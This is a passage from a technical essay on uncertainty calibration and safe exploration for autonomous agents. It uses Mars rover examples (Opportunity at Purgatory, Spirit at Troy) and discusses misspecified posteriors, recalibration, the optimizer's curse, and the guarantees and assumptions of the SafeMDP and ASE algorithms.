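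The posterior can also have the wrong width. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. In a correct, well-behaved model with plenty of data, it also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Jewson explains that this does not hold when the model is misspecified, because the posterior's variance no longer matches how much the estimate varies between data sets. With ten identical crossings on each kind of ground, the estimate's variance is ten times what the rover assumes. Even after the rover has seen many kinds of ground, its 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 46% of the time.

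*Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (2018) studies a prior that gives probability only to step functions. Credible sets contain the true function about as often as they should if it is a step function, but if it isn't, the probability that they contain it can fall to zero as the data accumulate.

Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle near the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a linear regression with 50 candidate variables, only four of which affected the outcome. In about half the data points, every variable and the outcome were exactly zero. The rest had twice the average noise variance. The model contained the correct regression line and was wrong only in assuming equal noise everywhere. Yet the posterior favoured models with too many variables, and over about the first 100 observations its average squared error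 was around three times that of the best available model. Its actual squared error also exceeded the error it predicted, so it was overconfident. With 100 candidate variables, it took longer to recover. When the noise was equal everywhere, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

This happens because Bayes' rule favors good predictions from the belief as a whole, and a mixture of poor models can predict better than the best single model. The complicated models agree at the easy points and disagree elsewhere, so their mixture resembles a model whose noise varies from place to place, which no single model in the belief allows. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that their example is especially unfavorable and leave open how often real data behave this way. But a rover that spends half its time on flat ground, where its movements are almost perfectly predictable, would collect fairly similar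 data.

### Shortcuts in the computation

Even with a correct model, most agents can't compute the exact posterior. Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation, replaces it with the closest distribution in which all the unknowns are independent. This discards what the agent knows about how the unknowns depend on each other.

Suppose a rover predicts wheel slip from the slope and softness of the ground, both measured relative to their averages. On all the ground it has crossed, steeper patches were softer by a matching amount. It has therefore learned the combined effect of slope and softness but can't separate the two. With a prior variance of 1 for each effect and a suitable amount of data, the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix is

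$$\begin{pmatrix}13&12\\12&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean-field approximation keeps only the two 13s. For patches equally far from average, the variances of the predicted slip, leaving out random noise, are:

| Ground | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Steep and soft, as in the data | 0.04 | 0.077 |
| Steep but firm, never visited | 1 | 0.077 |

The mean-field variance is 13 times too small on firm slopes, where the exact posterior is as uncertain as the prior, and almost double the correct value on familiar ground. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that this pattern is general for linear regression with a correct noise model and a prior that treats all directions alike. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is never below the exact one. This contradicts the common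 claim that the method always understates uncertainty. A calibration test on familiar ground could therefore make the rover look too cautious when it is badly overconfident elsewhere.

Gaps in the data cause a related error in neural networks. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field networks can be confident between two clusters of observations, where they have no data. A rover that has driven on a plateau and a crater floor, but never on the slope between them, has such a gap in its data. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) attributes this confidence to the approximation of the posterior, because a nearly exact computation doesn't show it. The problem may be worst in shallow networks, since in *Liberty or Depth* (2020) adding layers made mean-field networks better at expressing uncertainty in the gap.

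Another shortcut is to train a few models and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. Suppose five models were independent draws from the exact posterior, and the posterior gave a trap a probability of 10%. All five would still leave the trap out 59% of the time, and the planner would then calculate no risk from it. Real ensembles are often less varied than independent draws because their members share data and sometimes most of their parameters.

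Agents also tend to fix a model's settings at their best fit and ignore uncertainty about them. For a Gaussian process, the most important setting is usually the length scale, which controls how quickly the function can change across its inputs. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) reports that such best-fit settings vary a lot and lead to predictions that understate uncertainty.

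Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, prove a much stronger result for an idealized version of the problem. For a broad class of functions with roughness at every scale, the probability that the credible set contains the truth tends to zero as the data increase. The best-fit setting makes the function look smoother than it is, which is dangerous for a rover that has to climb back over the terrain. They also show that enlarging the set by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data restores coverage for many functions, and so does a similar adjustment to the fitted setting. For extremely smooth functions, a constant factor is enough.

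### Measurements on learned dynamics models

A learned dynamics model predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and commands. To predict further ahead, the model takes its own predictions as input, so errors can build up. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested a published model of this kind for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model contains five predictors and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree.

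Singh ran the released model on 20 non-overlapping trajectories from ten recorded episodes and counted how often the outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. This happens 68% of the time for a calibrated Gaussian prediction, but only 4.6% of the time for the model at 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. The model's disagreement still tended to be larger where its error was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90. To reach 68% coverage, however, the disagreement would have had to be 6.6 times as large after one step, 31 times after 100 steps and 42 times after 368 steps.

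An error of that size would ruin a safety margin. If errors were Gaussian, a planner could try to limit the risk of crossing a boundary to 1% by staying 2.33 predicted standard deviations away from it. If the true standard deviation were 31 times the predicted one, the actual risk would be about 47%.

Singh traces the overconfidence to three causes. The five predictors disagree too little even after one step. They also share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes; five separately trained models were about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, though still far too confident. The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back into all of them after each step, which stops their forecasts from diverging. Letting each predictor continue from its own forecast raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

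The model also computes a separate variance for random noise, and the training objective drives this towards zero. The objective is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For an observed outcome y, its expected value is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the data are. The released software doesn't use this variance when training a walking policy, but anyone who read it as the robot's real noise would be badly misled.

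The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat, simulated ground. The model may have trained on the same recordings that Singh used for testing, so its errors on new recordings could be larger. Singh's companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), uses the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. It also notes that the model's developers never claimed that the disagreement gave calibrated intervals.

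Other recent work suggests that calibration gets worse away from the training data. *ELLIPSE* (2026) predicts waypoints for a robot on stairs, with regions meant to contain the correct waypoint 90% of the time. In one test, where an operator steered the robot aggressively in zigzags, a version trained and calibrated only on clean demonstrations gave the smallest regions and the worst coverage. In simulations of a planar robot, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) used camera images to adjust the model's uncertainty to the surroundings. A version without the images couldn't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar surroundings, and its coverage in the unfamiliar ones sometimes fell below the 90% target.

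Reported calibration also depends on which intervals the researchers check. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) found that the coverage of its learned models' 10% intervals was always within nine percentage points of the target, which allows anything from 1% to 19%. Safe planning for a rover with a 2% limit on failure depends on the rare, large errors outside a 98% interval, which the coverage of 10% intervals doesn't measure.

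### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration compares a model's past predictions with what happened and adjusts its stated uncertainty. Singh fitted one uncertainty multiplier for each forecast length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought coverage at one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of the 68% target at all six forecast lengths. At 100 steps, however, the two-standard-deviation interval still covered only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%. Errors beyond this interval were therefore more than three times as common as predicted, and a return guarantee has to limit these large errors. Results were mixed on recordings outside a model's training data.

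Conformal prediction, another kind of recalibration, does not assume that errors are Gaussian. It usually divides each past error by its predicted uncertainty, then finds a multiple of that uncertainty large enough to cover the required share of errors. It needs at least 49 past errors for 98% coverage, and 19,999 if the probability of an error outside the bound must be at most 0.00005, the limit in the earlier calculation. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. A first crossing on a new kind of ground is not exchangeable with fifty crossings on five familiar kinds.

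Even when the condition holds, the basic guarantee applies only to the average over cases. If 95% of the ground is familiar and the intervals there cover 93% of outcomes, but those on the remaining 5% cover only 40%, overall coverage is still just above 90%. Adjusting the intervals separately for each type of ground helps if the robot can recognize the types and has data on each. When *ELLIPSE* used more varied data to recalibrate the version trained on clean demonstrations, coverage improved considerably, but only because the regions became much larger. With regions that large, a rover might find no acceptable route.

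This matters for safety proofs that assume a calibrated model. For example, *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars at every state and action. It notes that one-step neural-network predictions can be recalibrated, but recalibrating on recorded data establishes only average coverage for situations like those in the recordings, which is weaker than coverage at every state and action.

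Another remedy changes the posterior itself by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1, called the learning rate, so that the data count for less. In the crossing example, w = 0.1 turns (1 − q)⁵⁰ into (1 − q)⁵ and gives the right answer, 1/7. But it is hard to know what w should be. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it by testing how well random draws from the posterior predict each next observation. In their simulations, this largely removed the excess error, whereas choosing w by ordinary Bayesian methods failed. Jewson adds that a single learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty of every unknown at once.

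### Selection by the planner

A belief that is almost perfectly calibrated on average can still mislead a planner, because the planner chooses the routes that the belief rates as safe. Suppose there are 1,000 routes, each with a true 5% chance of no return. The belief is right about 980 of them but gives the other 20 a 0% chance. Its average prediction is 4.9%, an error of only 0.1 percentage points. If the planner allows at most a 1% chance of no return (δ = 0.01), it admits only the 20 misjudged routes, each of which has five times the allowed chance.

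A more thorough search makes this worse. If each route independently has a 2% chance of wrongly appearing safe, a planner has an 18% chance of finding at least one such route when it considers ten, and an 87% chance when it considers 100.

The effect appears even if the estimate for each route is right on average. Let f̂ᵢ be an unbiased estimate of the failure probability fᵢ of route i. If the planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, then

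$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat f_i\big]\;\le\;\min_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f_i\big]\;=\;\min_i f_i,$$

and the chosen route can't be safer than the safest one. Its estimate is therefore too low on average, or at best correct. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias in the same way from Jensen's inequality. Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. Statisticians have several corrections, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best one depends on the decision-maker's goal.

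*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case with a misspecified model. The model is a straight line fitted to data on treatments between 0 and 1, and an optimizer using it picks treatment 1, where the actual benefit is zero. The model is accurate and calibrated on the original data but wrong at treatment 1. In Singh's audit, which may be related, 18 adjusted copies of the ANYmal model predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced walking policies that failed. Singh doesn't show that selection caused the failures, but better average predictions didn't guarantee a better policy.

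An exact posterior under the right prior avoids the curse on average because it already accounts for evidence that, by chance, makes a route look safer than it is. Suppose ten of the 1,000 routes are free of risk and the other 990 each have a 5% chance of no return. A survey marks all ten safe routes as "0%", but also marks 20 of the others by mistake. Only a third of the marked routes are risk-free, so a rover that knows these frequencies gives each one a failure probability of two-thirds of 5%, or about 3.3%, and the planner rejects them all. If δ were 0.04, the planner would accept them, and about 3.3% of trips would fail, as predicted.

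This protection doesn't extend to a single fixed environment. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that, for any fixed truth, there are false statements to which the posterior will almost always give a high probability. Suppose the failure rate is exactly 5%. The statement "the failure rate is not within 0.0001 of 5%" is false, but a smooth posterior will give it a probability close to 1 until the rover has an enormous amount of data. A planner usually asks less artificial questions, but its search can still find a false statement that the posterior rates as probable.

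Operators can check for selection errors by testing the routes the planner chose rather than a random sample of routes. In the first example, a second survey with independent errors would wrongly clear only 2% of the 20 admitted routes, or 0.4 on average. But if both surveys rely on the same faulty model of how wheels move through sand, the second could clear all 20 again. In the straight-line example, holding out data for the final evaluation doesn't help either, because a line fitted to the new data is wrong in the same place.

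## Traps the belief leaves out: the argument and the record of real rovers

An overconfident posterior gives the true environment too little weight, but a belief can also give it none, as with the thin crust over dust. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood at every update, so no amount of data will raise it.

Let M* be the floor with the crust, where return is certain to fail, and suppose that the rover's belief covers only firm floors with a ramp. Then

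$$\sum_M \beta(M)\,f(M)=0\quad\text{while}\quad f(M^*)=1.$$

The planner computes a return probability of 1, with no penalty for uncertainty, so it approves the descent even if the operators set δ to 0.

The rover's posterior may show no sign of the error, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. If every environment in the belief gives an observation the same one-in-a-million probability, that probability cancels and the posterior doesn't change. The calculation fails only if every environment gives the observation a probability of exactly 0, since each posterior weight is then 0 divided by 0.

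Replacing the zero with a tiny number makes learning possible in principle. Twelve independent observations, each ten times as likely with a crust as without one, would raise a weight of 10⁻¹² to about even odds. But until those observations arrive, the planner treats 10⁻¹² the same as 0, because both are far below any practical δ.

### How a trap gets left out

Designers can know about a kind of trap and still assign it zero probability. For example, they might model each square as either "firm" or "soft" but set the probability of "soft" to 0 in an area where earlier drives went well. They can correct this by raising that probability.

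A missing state variable is harder to repair. If the model describes squares only by their height, it cannot distinguish rock from dust at the same height, and no prior over heights can assign probability to a soft patch. The designers could make every move fail at random 1% of the time. That might match the average loss, but the model would still predict a 99% chance of success for a second attempt on a square where the rover has just sunk. It would also treat the drive back over a square like the drive out, although a crust might hold the first time and break the second.

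A model can include the firmness of the ground and still generalize wrongly from visited to unvisited ground. Suppose a rover's belief assigns 90% probability to all ripples of a certain height being firm and 10% to all of them being soft. One safe crossing rules out "all soft", so the computed risk at every later ripple of that height is exactly 0. If 3% of these ripples are really soft, the computed risk is wrong because the initial belief gave no probability to a mix of firm and soft ripples.

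The rover can't simply drop such rules. Suppose it treats each ripple separately and gives each a 3% chance of being soft. After thirty safe crossings, the computed risk of the next one is still 3%. With δ = 0.02, the rover never crosses a ripple. With δ = 0.05, it will cross any ripple, and it learns that one is soft only by sinking into it. This is why Moldovan and Abbeel want beliefs that link one place to another.

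But the rover can't tell from the ground it has visited whether the link holds for the next square, because two environments that differ only in that square fit the data so far equally well. A soil measurement might support a better rule than ripple height does, but the rover would still need a rule connecting that measurement to what happens under its wheels.

### A model of height and slope

Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation has no variable for the ground's strength. Whether a move succeeds depends only on the slope, and the rover is uncertain only about the terrain's heights. On a level plain it has already measured, the rover computes a chance of return close to 1, whether the plain is bedrock or dust.

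In such a rover's model, a move fails only if the slope is outside the limits. If the wheels spun on level sand and the planner updated its belief on the failed move, the most probable explanation would be that the next square, 20 metres away, is at least 1.75 metres higher. The rover's own height measurement has a standard deviation of about 2 cm at that distance, so this explanation requires an error of more than 80 standard deviations. It would still have the highest probability under Bayes' rule because the model does not include soft ground as an alternative.

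The 5-degree climbing limit makes some allowance for poor grip, though the allowance is the same everywhere. Moldovan and Abbeel's example leaves out soil, but their constraint would work with a soil variable because they allow beliefs of any form.

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity both drove onto hazardous ground that would have looked safe on a height map. People on Earth planned the drives, and neither rover ran the return-constraint algorithm, which Moldovan and Abbeel published after both incidents. The two cases are therefore evidence of how terrain descriptions omit traps, but they don't show how often the algorithm would fail.

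### Opportunity in a sand ripple

Opportunity landed on a plain called Meridiani Planum in January 2004. Its team knew about soft ground well before the rover got stuck. *Overview of the Opportunity Mars Exploration Rover Mission to Meridiani Planum* (Squyres, Arvidson and colleagues, 2006) describes a field of dunes on the floor of Endurance crater that the team studied only from a distance, because the soil nearby threatened to trap the rover. Before the rover entered the crater, tests on Earth had shown that it could both descend and climb rocky slopes of up to about 30 degrees, and the team chose an entry point to suit. Opportunity drove out about six months later.

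On the plains to the south, the team turned off many of the safeguards for detecting slipping or sinking wheels so that the rover could cover several kilometres. Squyres and colleagues say that this worked well for several kilometres, including crossings of many large ripples. On 26 April 2005 the planned drive was 90 metres. According to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005), the rover had covered nearly 40 metres when its wheels began to slip. They turned enough to cover the remaining 50 metres or so, but the rover stayed where it was. All six wheels sank deep into a ripple that the team later named Purgatory.

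Engineers measure slip by comparing how far the rover travels with how far its wheels turn:

$$\text{slip}=100\%\times\left(1-\frac{\text{distance travelled}}{\text{distance the wheels turned}}\right).$$

The slip at Purgatory was effectively 100%. Sand alone doesn't explain this, because *Riding Ripples And Working Issues* (2005) reports an average slip of only 2.5% on a 30-metre drive that October, mostly over sand.

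The ripple gave little visible reason for concern. According to the announcement carried by Universe Today, the team planned to study what made it different from dozens of similar ripples the rover had crossed easily. Dozens of safe crossings are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If 3% of ripples were soft, a rover would still have a 40% chance of crossing thirty in a row safely. Suppose a planner initially considered "all ripples are firm" and "3% are soft" equally likely. Thirty safe crossings would lower its estimate of the risk at the next ripple from 1.5% to about 0.9%, even if the true risk were 3%.

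A better map of heights would not have solved the problem. The ripple was about a third of a metre tall and 2.5 metres wide, according to *Looking Back at Purgatory Dune* from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). If its sides were equally steep, they sloped at about 15 degrees. On a detailed map, a slope limit of 5 degrees would rule out this ripple, but also the dozens of similar ones that were harmless. On a grid of 20-metre squares, the ripple would be practically invisible because it would raise the average height of a square by only about 2 cm.

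A later incident separates the effect of soil from that of slope more clearly. In April 2010 Opportunity's slip reached about 58% on the side of another ripple, although the rover was tilted by only about 8 degrees. Arvidson, Ashley and colleagues (2011), in *Opportunity Mars Rover mission*, reproduced the slip in a computer model of the rover on soft soil. They adjusted several soil properties until the model matched the real drive, so the result explains the slip but doesn't show that they could have predicted it.

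Predictions of slip had been uneven from the start. *Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Cheng, Maimone and Matthies, 2006) reports that estimates from tests on Earth matched the slip on some of the sand at Meridiani remarkably well. Slip was extremely hard to predict on mixed ground, such as when a drive crossed both rock and loose soil.

The rover took more than five weeks to get out of Purgatory. Engineers first tested techniques on Earth in soil that resembled the Martian sand. They then commanded 192 metres of wheel turns before the rover came free in early June. Purgatory was not a trap in the strict sense, because a policy led out of it, but it took a team on Earth to find that policy.

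Afterwards Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, said in *A Mars Rover’s Great Escape* that the team would turn many of the safety checks back on and try to keep the rover in the troughs between dunes. The team also began to use more information from orbit. Arvidson and colleagues describe steering around fields of large ripples using orbital photographs and maps of thermal inertia, which measures how strongly the ground resists changes in temperature. Ripples that have trapped fine dust have a lower thermal inertia than bedrock, so these maps contain information about soil that a height map lacks.

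Even this would not necessarily have revealed the danger at Purgatory. Purgatory was in a region of relatively small ripples and fairly uniform, high thermal inertia, and the change to larger ripples and more varied thermal inertia begins about 280 metres further south.

### Spirit at Troy

Four years later, Spirit was driving around a low plateau called Home Plate, on the other side of the planet. One of its six wheels had stopped working three years before. In April 2009 its wheels broke through a crust at a place the team named Troy, and by 6 May they had sunk about halfway into the ground, as JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009) describes.

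After Purgatory, everyone on the two missions must have known that soft ground could trap a rover, but such ground was hard to recognize. Arvidson and Bell (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, report that a thin, sulfate-rich crust covered a mixture of sulfate and basaltic sand on the side of a shallow crater 8 metres wide. A darker surface layer hid the soft material, so the site does not stand out in an earlier panorama that NASA published. Arvidson told the newspaper Student Life, in *Mars rover on its last wheels* (2009), "You can’t see those sulfate sands until you turn them up."

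The terrain heights did contain a clue, though. The team made a topographic map from pictures Spirit had taken before it sank. The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* explains that once the team subtracted the area's general slope, the map showed a subtle depression, with the rover's left wheels inside it and its right wheels outside. A planner that checked only for steep slopes would have had no reason to avoid this depression. To treat it as a warning, the planner would have needed a belief linking shallow depressions with soft filling.

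The first attempts to drive out made the wheels slip severely and sink further. JPL suspended driving in May, partly because the underside of the rover might soon touch rocks, which would make escape harder. JPL's *Test Rover Sinks into Prepared Soil* (2009) shows engineers deliberately getting a test rover stuck in a bed of soft soil on Earth on 30 June. JPL resumed driving on Mars in November. It planned to follow the rover's own tracks back north and expected slow progress, if any (JPL, *Tracks in Path Out*).

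In January 2010, ten months after the wheels broke through, NASA announced that Spirit would probably never leave Troy. The rover continued its scientific work there. Contact ended on 22 March, according to Wikipedia's *Spirit (rover)*.

It is hard to say whether Troy would have trapped a rover in good condition. Spirit had to push or drag its dead wheel, which made escape harder. A perfect model of the soil that left out the state of the wheels could therefore still have been wrong about the risk.

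### A hypothesis for everything else

One way to handle omitted traps is to add a catch-all hypothesis to the detailed ones in the belief, giving it some weight to cover whatever the designers didn't think of. Bayes' rule can't update this hypothesis unless it makes predictions, so a cautious designer might have it predict that every new step leads into a trap.

Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of 0.02. Every new step then has a computed failure probability of at least

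$$0.02\times 1=0.02,$$

and with δ = 0.01 the planner forbids them all. The rover could disprove the catch-all only by surviving a new step, which it may not take, so the deadlock lasts unless help or information arrives from outside. The hypothesis also adds the same 0.02 to a short roll onto solid rock as to a drop over a ledge, so it can't show the planner which step is more dangerous.

Setting δ = 0.05 creates the opposite problem. The planner may approve a new step, and if the rover survives it, the catch-all's prediction was false and its weight drops to 0 for good. One safe metre on bedrock would therefore remove the catch-all's protection against a soft ripple a kilometre away.

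A milder catch-all might give each new step an independent 25% chance of leading into a trap. With a weight of 0.02, it adds a risk of 0.005, which leaves room for exploration at δ = 0.01. After ten safe new steps, its weight is about 0.001 and the added risk about 0.0003. This version lets the rover move and keeps some weight after the first safe steps, but safe steps in one place still make the rover more confident about other places. The weight and failure rate the designer chooses determine how far the rover may go before it has any evidence about either number.

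The reserved weight also does not count as weight on the true environment in the bound δ/w. It sits on a hypothesis in which every new step is unsafe, whereas in the true environment perhaps one ripple in dozens is soft. A single safe step can disprove that hypothesis while the soft ripple is still there.

A designer could apply the catch-all only to ground that looks unfamiliar. The rover could then drive freely over familiar terrain but would stop at, say, a surface with a colour it had never seen. This rule might well have approved the drives at Purgatory and Troy, because Purgatory resembled ripples that Opportunity had already crossed, and the dark layer at Troy hid the soft soil beneath it.

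### Warning while return is still possible

Another reply is to watch for prediction errors and stop when they become large. Such a monitor measures how improbable an observation is under the whole belief, so it can raise an alarm even when the observation leaves the posterior unchanged. It doesn't need to identify the cause. For example, a rover whose belief doesn't include soft sand can still detect that its wheels turned far enough to travel 5 metres but it moved only 3.

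Opportunity's drivers adopted this approach after Purgatory. Software on the rover compared images of its surroundings to measure the true distance travelled and stopped the drive if the slip exceeded a limit. Rover driver Maxwell told SpaceRef that Opportunity now stopped for a check about every 5 metres, which was slower but safer. The main incidents were:

| Date | Detection of slip | What happened |
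|---|---|---|
| April 2005 (Purgatory) | Many safeguards off | The wheels turned about 50 metres without progress; escape took more than five weeks |
| October 2005 | Check after the first 5 metres | The slip was 44.5%, above a limit of 40%; the rover drove back out two Martian days later |
| May 2006 (Jammerbugt ripple) | The rover detected that it was not advancing | The rear wheels sank partway up their hubs; the rover got out after six Martian days of extraction |
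| April 2010 | Checks about every 20 metres | The slip was about 58%; the rover backed out in one drive |

In the 2006 case, the rover ended the drive itself. Squyres said the situation was not as bad as at Purgatory, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*. These incidents involved different ripples, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the checks.

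However, stopping early should help for a physical reason. When a wheel sinks, more soil resists its motion, so it needs more torque and slips more, which digs it in deeper. Arvidson and colleagues describe this continuing until the soil gives way and the rover stops moving forward. A rover that stops early may still be able to reverse along its own tracks, but driving on may turn a recoverable position into a trap.

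A monitor works only if a check falls between the first detectable sign and the point of no return. Suppose 5 metres of wheel turning separate the two. Checks every 5 metres will always catch the problem in time, but checks every 20 metres will catch it only 25% of the time if their positions are unrelated to where the soft ground begins. Arvidson and colleagues call the stop in April 2010 "fortuitous" because the checks were so far apart.

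If the model leaves out a kind of trap, nobody knows in advance how long this interval will be, and it may be zero. A crust can support a rover normally until the crust breaks. At the ledge without a ramp, the first prediction error occurs only when the rover tries to climb.

Operators can sometimes find that error sooner by testing the return early. On 11 September 2007, Opportunity drove a short way into Victoria crater and back out before starting a longer descent, from which it climbed out in August 2008. The short trip tested the rover's grip on the slope while it had only a little way to climb, but it could not test the ground further down. Operators cannot run this kind of test at a ledge, because the rover has to descend the whole drop at once.

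## Guarantees built on confidence sets, and tests of their assumptions

A planner does not have to average over a belief. It can instead list every environment that the data have not ruled out, and act only if return is safe in all of them. Such a list is a confidence set if it contains the true environment M* with probability at least 1 − η. Let C(D) be the set built from data D, and suppose the rover acts only when

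$$f(M,D)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } M\in C(D).$$

Whenever C(D) contains M*, the rover's true chance of failure is at most ε. This guarantee applies to the true environment, and the argument for it uses no prior.

At the ledge, this rule is stricter than the belief-relative constraint. A ledge without a ramp shows a streak 10% of the time, so with η = 0.05, seeing a streak does not remove "no ramp" from the set. One member of the set without a ramp is enough to forbid the descent, so the rover stays on the plateau whether seven ledges in eight have a ramp or only one in eight.

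The confidence set is hard to build because any finite amount of data is compatible with an environment in which the next square is a pit. The designer therefore has to exclude some environments by assumption.

### SafeMDP, step by step

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that explores a finite set of states. It assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but does not know the safety feature, a number r(s) for each state that must never fall below a threshold h. In the paper's Mars experiment, the feature instead belongs to each move and equals the height of the square the rover leaves minus the height of the square it enters, so a steep climb has a large negative value.

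The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It starts from a seed set of states that are known to be safe. The agent must be able to travel between any two of them without leaving the set. A single square where the rover can stay put is enough.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to noisy measurements of the feature. This gives each state a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an interval μ ± √β σ. The algorithm intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so a state that has passed as safe never loses that status. Let ℓ(s) be the lower end of the result.
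3. It extends the safe set to nearby states. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the feature can change per unit of distance. A state s passes if some state s′ already in the set satisfies ℓ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
4. It keeps only those states that the agent can enter in one move from the current set, and from which it can get back to that set through states that have also passed step 3. The way back may take many moves.
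5. It looks for states in the set where a favourable measurement could certify new states. It sends the agent to the one with the widest interval, along the shortest safe path, and takes a measurement there.

The algorithm stops when the intervals of all these candidates are narrower than a chosen tolerance.

Step 4 is the return requirement. Driving down into a crater can pass step 3, because a descent never has a large negative value. But the crater floor fails step 4 until the rover can certify every move on some route back up.

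The theorem's guarantee holds in the real environment. For any fixed feature that satisfies the assumptions, with probability at least 1 − η, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. It also explores everything that an algorithm with the same seed and measurement accuracy could certify. The guarantee does not require the feature to be drawn from a Gaussian process, because the process is used only to compute the intervals.

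The intervals have to be very wide, though. The paper sets

$$\beta_t = 2B+300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\eta),$$

where B limits how irregular the feature can be and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide about it. With η = 0.05 and t = 10, β is at least 44,600 even if γ_t is only 1, and the interval extends 211 standard deviations to each side. A height that the rover knows with a standard deviation of 7.5 cm would be uncertain by almost 16 metres either way. On the one-metre squares of the Mars experiment, the threshold allows a climb of 47 cm, so the rover would never leave its seed set.

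The designers therefore fixed β at 2 in the experiment. They also decided which moves were safe directly from the Gaussian-process intervals, without the Lipschitz constant, and tuned the other settings until the rover was safe and able to explore. On a 120 by 70 metre area of real Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe move. A version without the return requirement soon reached a place with no safe path onward. A version without the slope limit drove over the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

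These runs show that the rover needed both requirements on this map, but they don't test the theorem. Under the paper's definition of the interval, β = 2 means about 1.4 standard deviations. Even if the Gaussian-process belief were exactly right, a move that only just passed would be below the threshold about 8% of the time. The rover also had a margin that isn't part of the theorem, because the designers set the threshold at a slope of 25 degrees and took the rover's real limit to be 30.

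Like Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated rover, this one has no variable for soft ground, so it would accept a gently sloping ripple of sand.

### Practising on similar ground

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* drops the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. Its algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), learns the probabilities of random outcomes while exploring. The paper's motivating example is a tightrope walker who first practises on a rope a few feet above the ground.

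The designer tells the agent which situations are similar, using two functions. One of them, α, matches each outcome s′ in one situation with an outcome in the other. The other, Δ, limits how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ in total:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\;\le\;\Delta.$$

T(s, a, s′) is the true probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and symbols with tildes refer to the similar situation. If the ropes are identical, Δ is 0, and every step on the practice rope counts as a step on the real one.

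ASE allows an action only if some policy then leads back to the starting set with probability 1, without any dangerous action on the way. The agent must therefore know every possible outcome, including rare ones. No finite number of trials can exclude an outcome of arbitrarily small probability, so the designer supplies a number τ and assumes that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ.

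With τ = 0.01, a possible outcome has less than a 5% chance of staying unseen in 299 trials. If the trials are on a practice rope with Δ = τ/4, the corresponding outcome has a probability of at least 0.0075, so 398 trials are needed for the same confidence. The theorem requires more trials than this because it covers all outcomes of all actions at once.

Safety rests on four things that the agent receives in advance:

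- a safe starting set within which it can travel freely
- knowledge of which actions are immediately dangerous
- correct analogies
- a correct τ.

Further assumptions, such as that every safe return path resembles something the agent can already practise to within τ/4, ensure that the agent makes progress. Under all these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − η, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is stronger than a separate guarantee for each step, because the risks of those would add up. ASE also performs nearly as well as the best safe policy on all but a limited number of steps.

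One assumption about progress is that the agent can travel between any two states in a known set reasonably quickly. The paper considers violations contrived and gives an evenly balanced random walk as an example, but that walk meets the condition because it covers n squares in roughly n² steps. A rover climbing loose rock might violate it. If the rover moves up one square a third of the time and slides back one square otherwise, it needs 6.3 million attempts on average to climb 20 squares.

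An error in τ is more dangerous. Suppose the designer sets τ = 0.05 for the sandy ramp, where the rover really has a 2% chance of getting stuck on each climb. At 95% confidence, 59 climbs without a failure rule out any failure probability of 5% or more. But the rover will complete 59 climbs in a row 30% of the time, and the agent would then treat getting stuck as impossible.

In five trials in each of two simulated worlds, ASE and the other safe algorithms never reached an unsafe state. Three algorithms that used the same analogies without the safety restriction reached between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states on average in one world, and between 83 and 768 in the other. In the second world, a platform game, two positions are analogous if they have the same surface (sand, ice or concrete) and differ only in horizontal position. A rule like this, applied to Meridiani Planum, would have counted dozens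 of safe ripple crossings as evidence about Purgatory.

### The norm in the Gaussian-process bound

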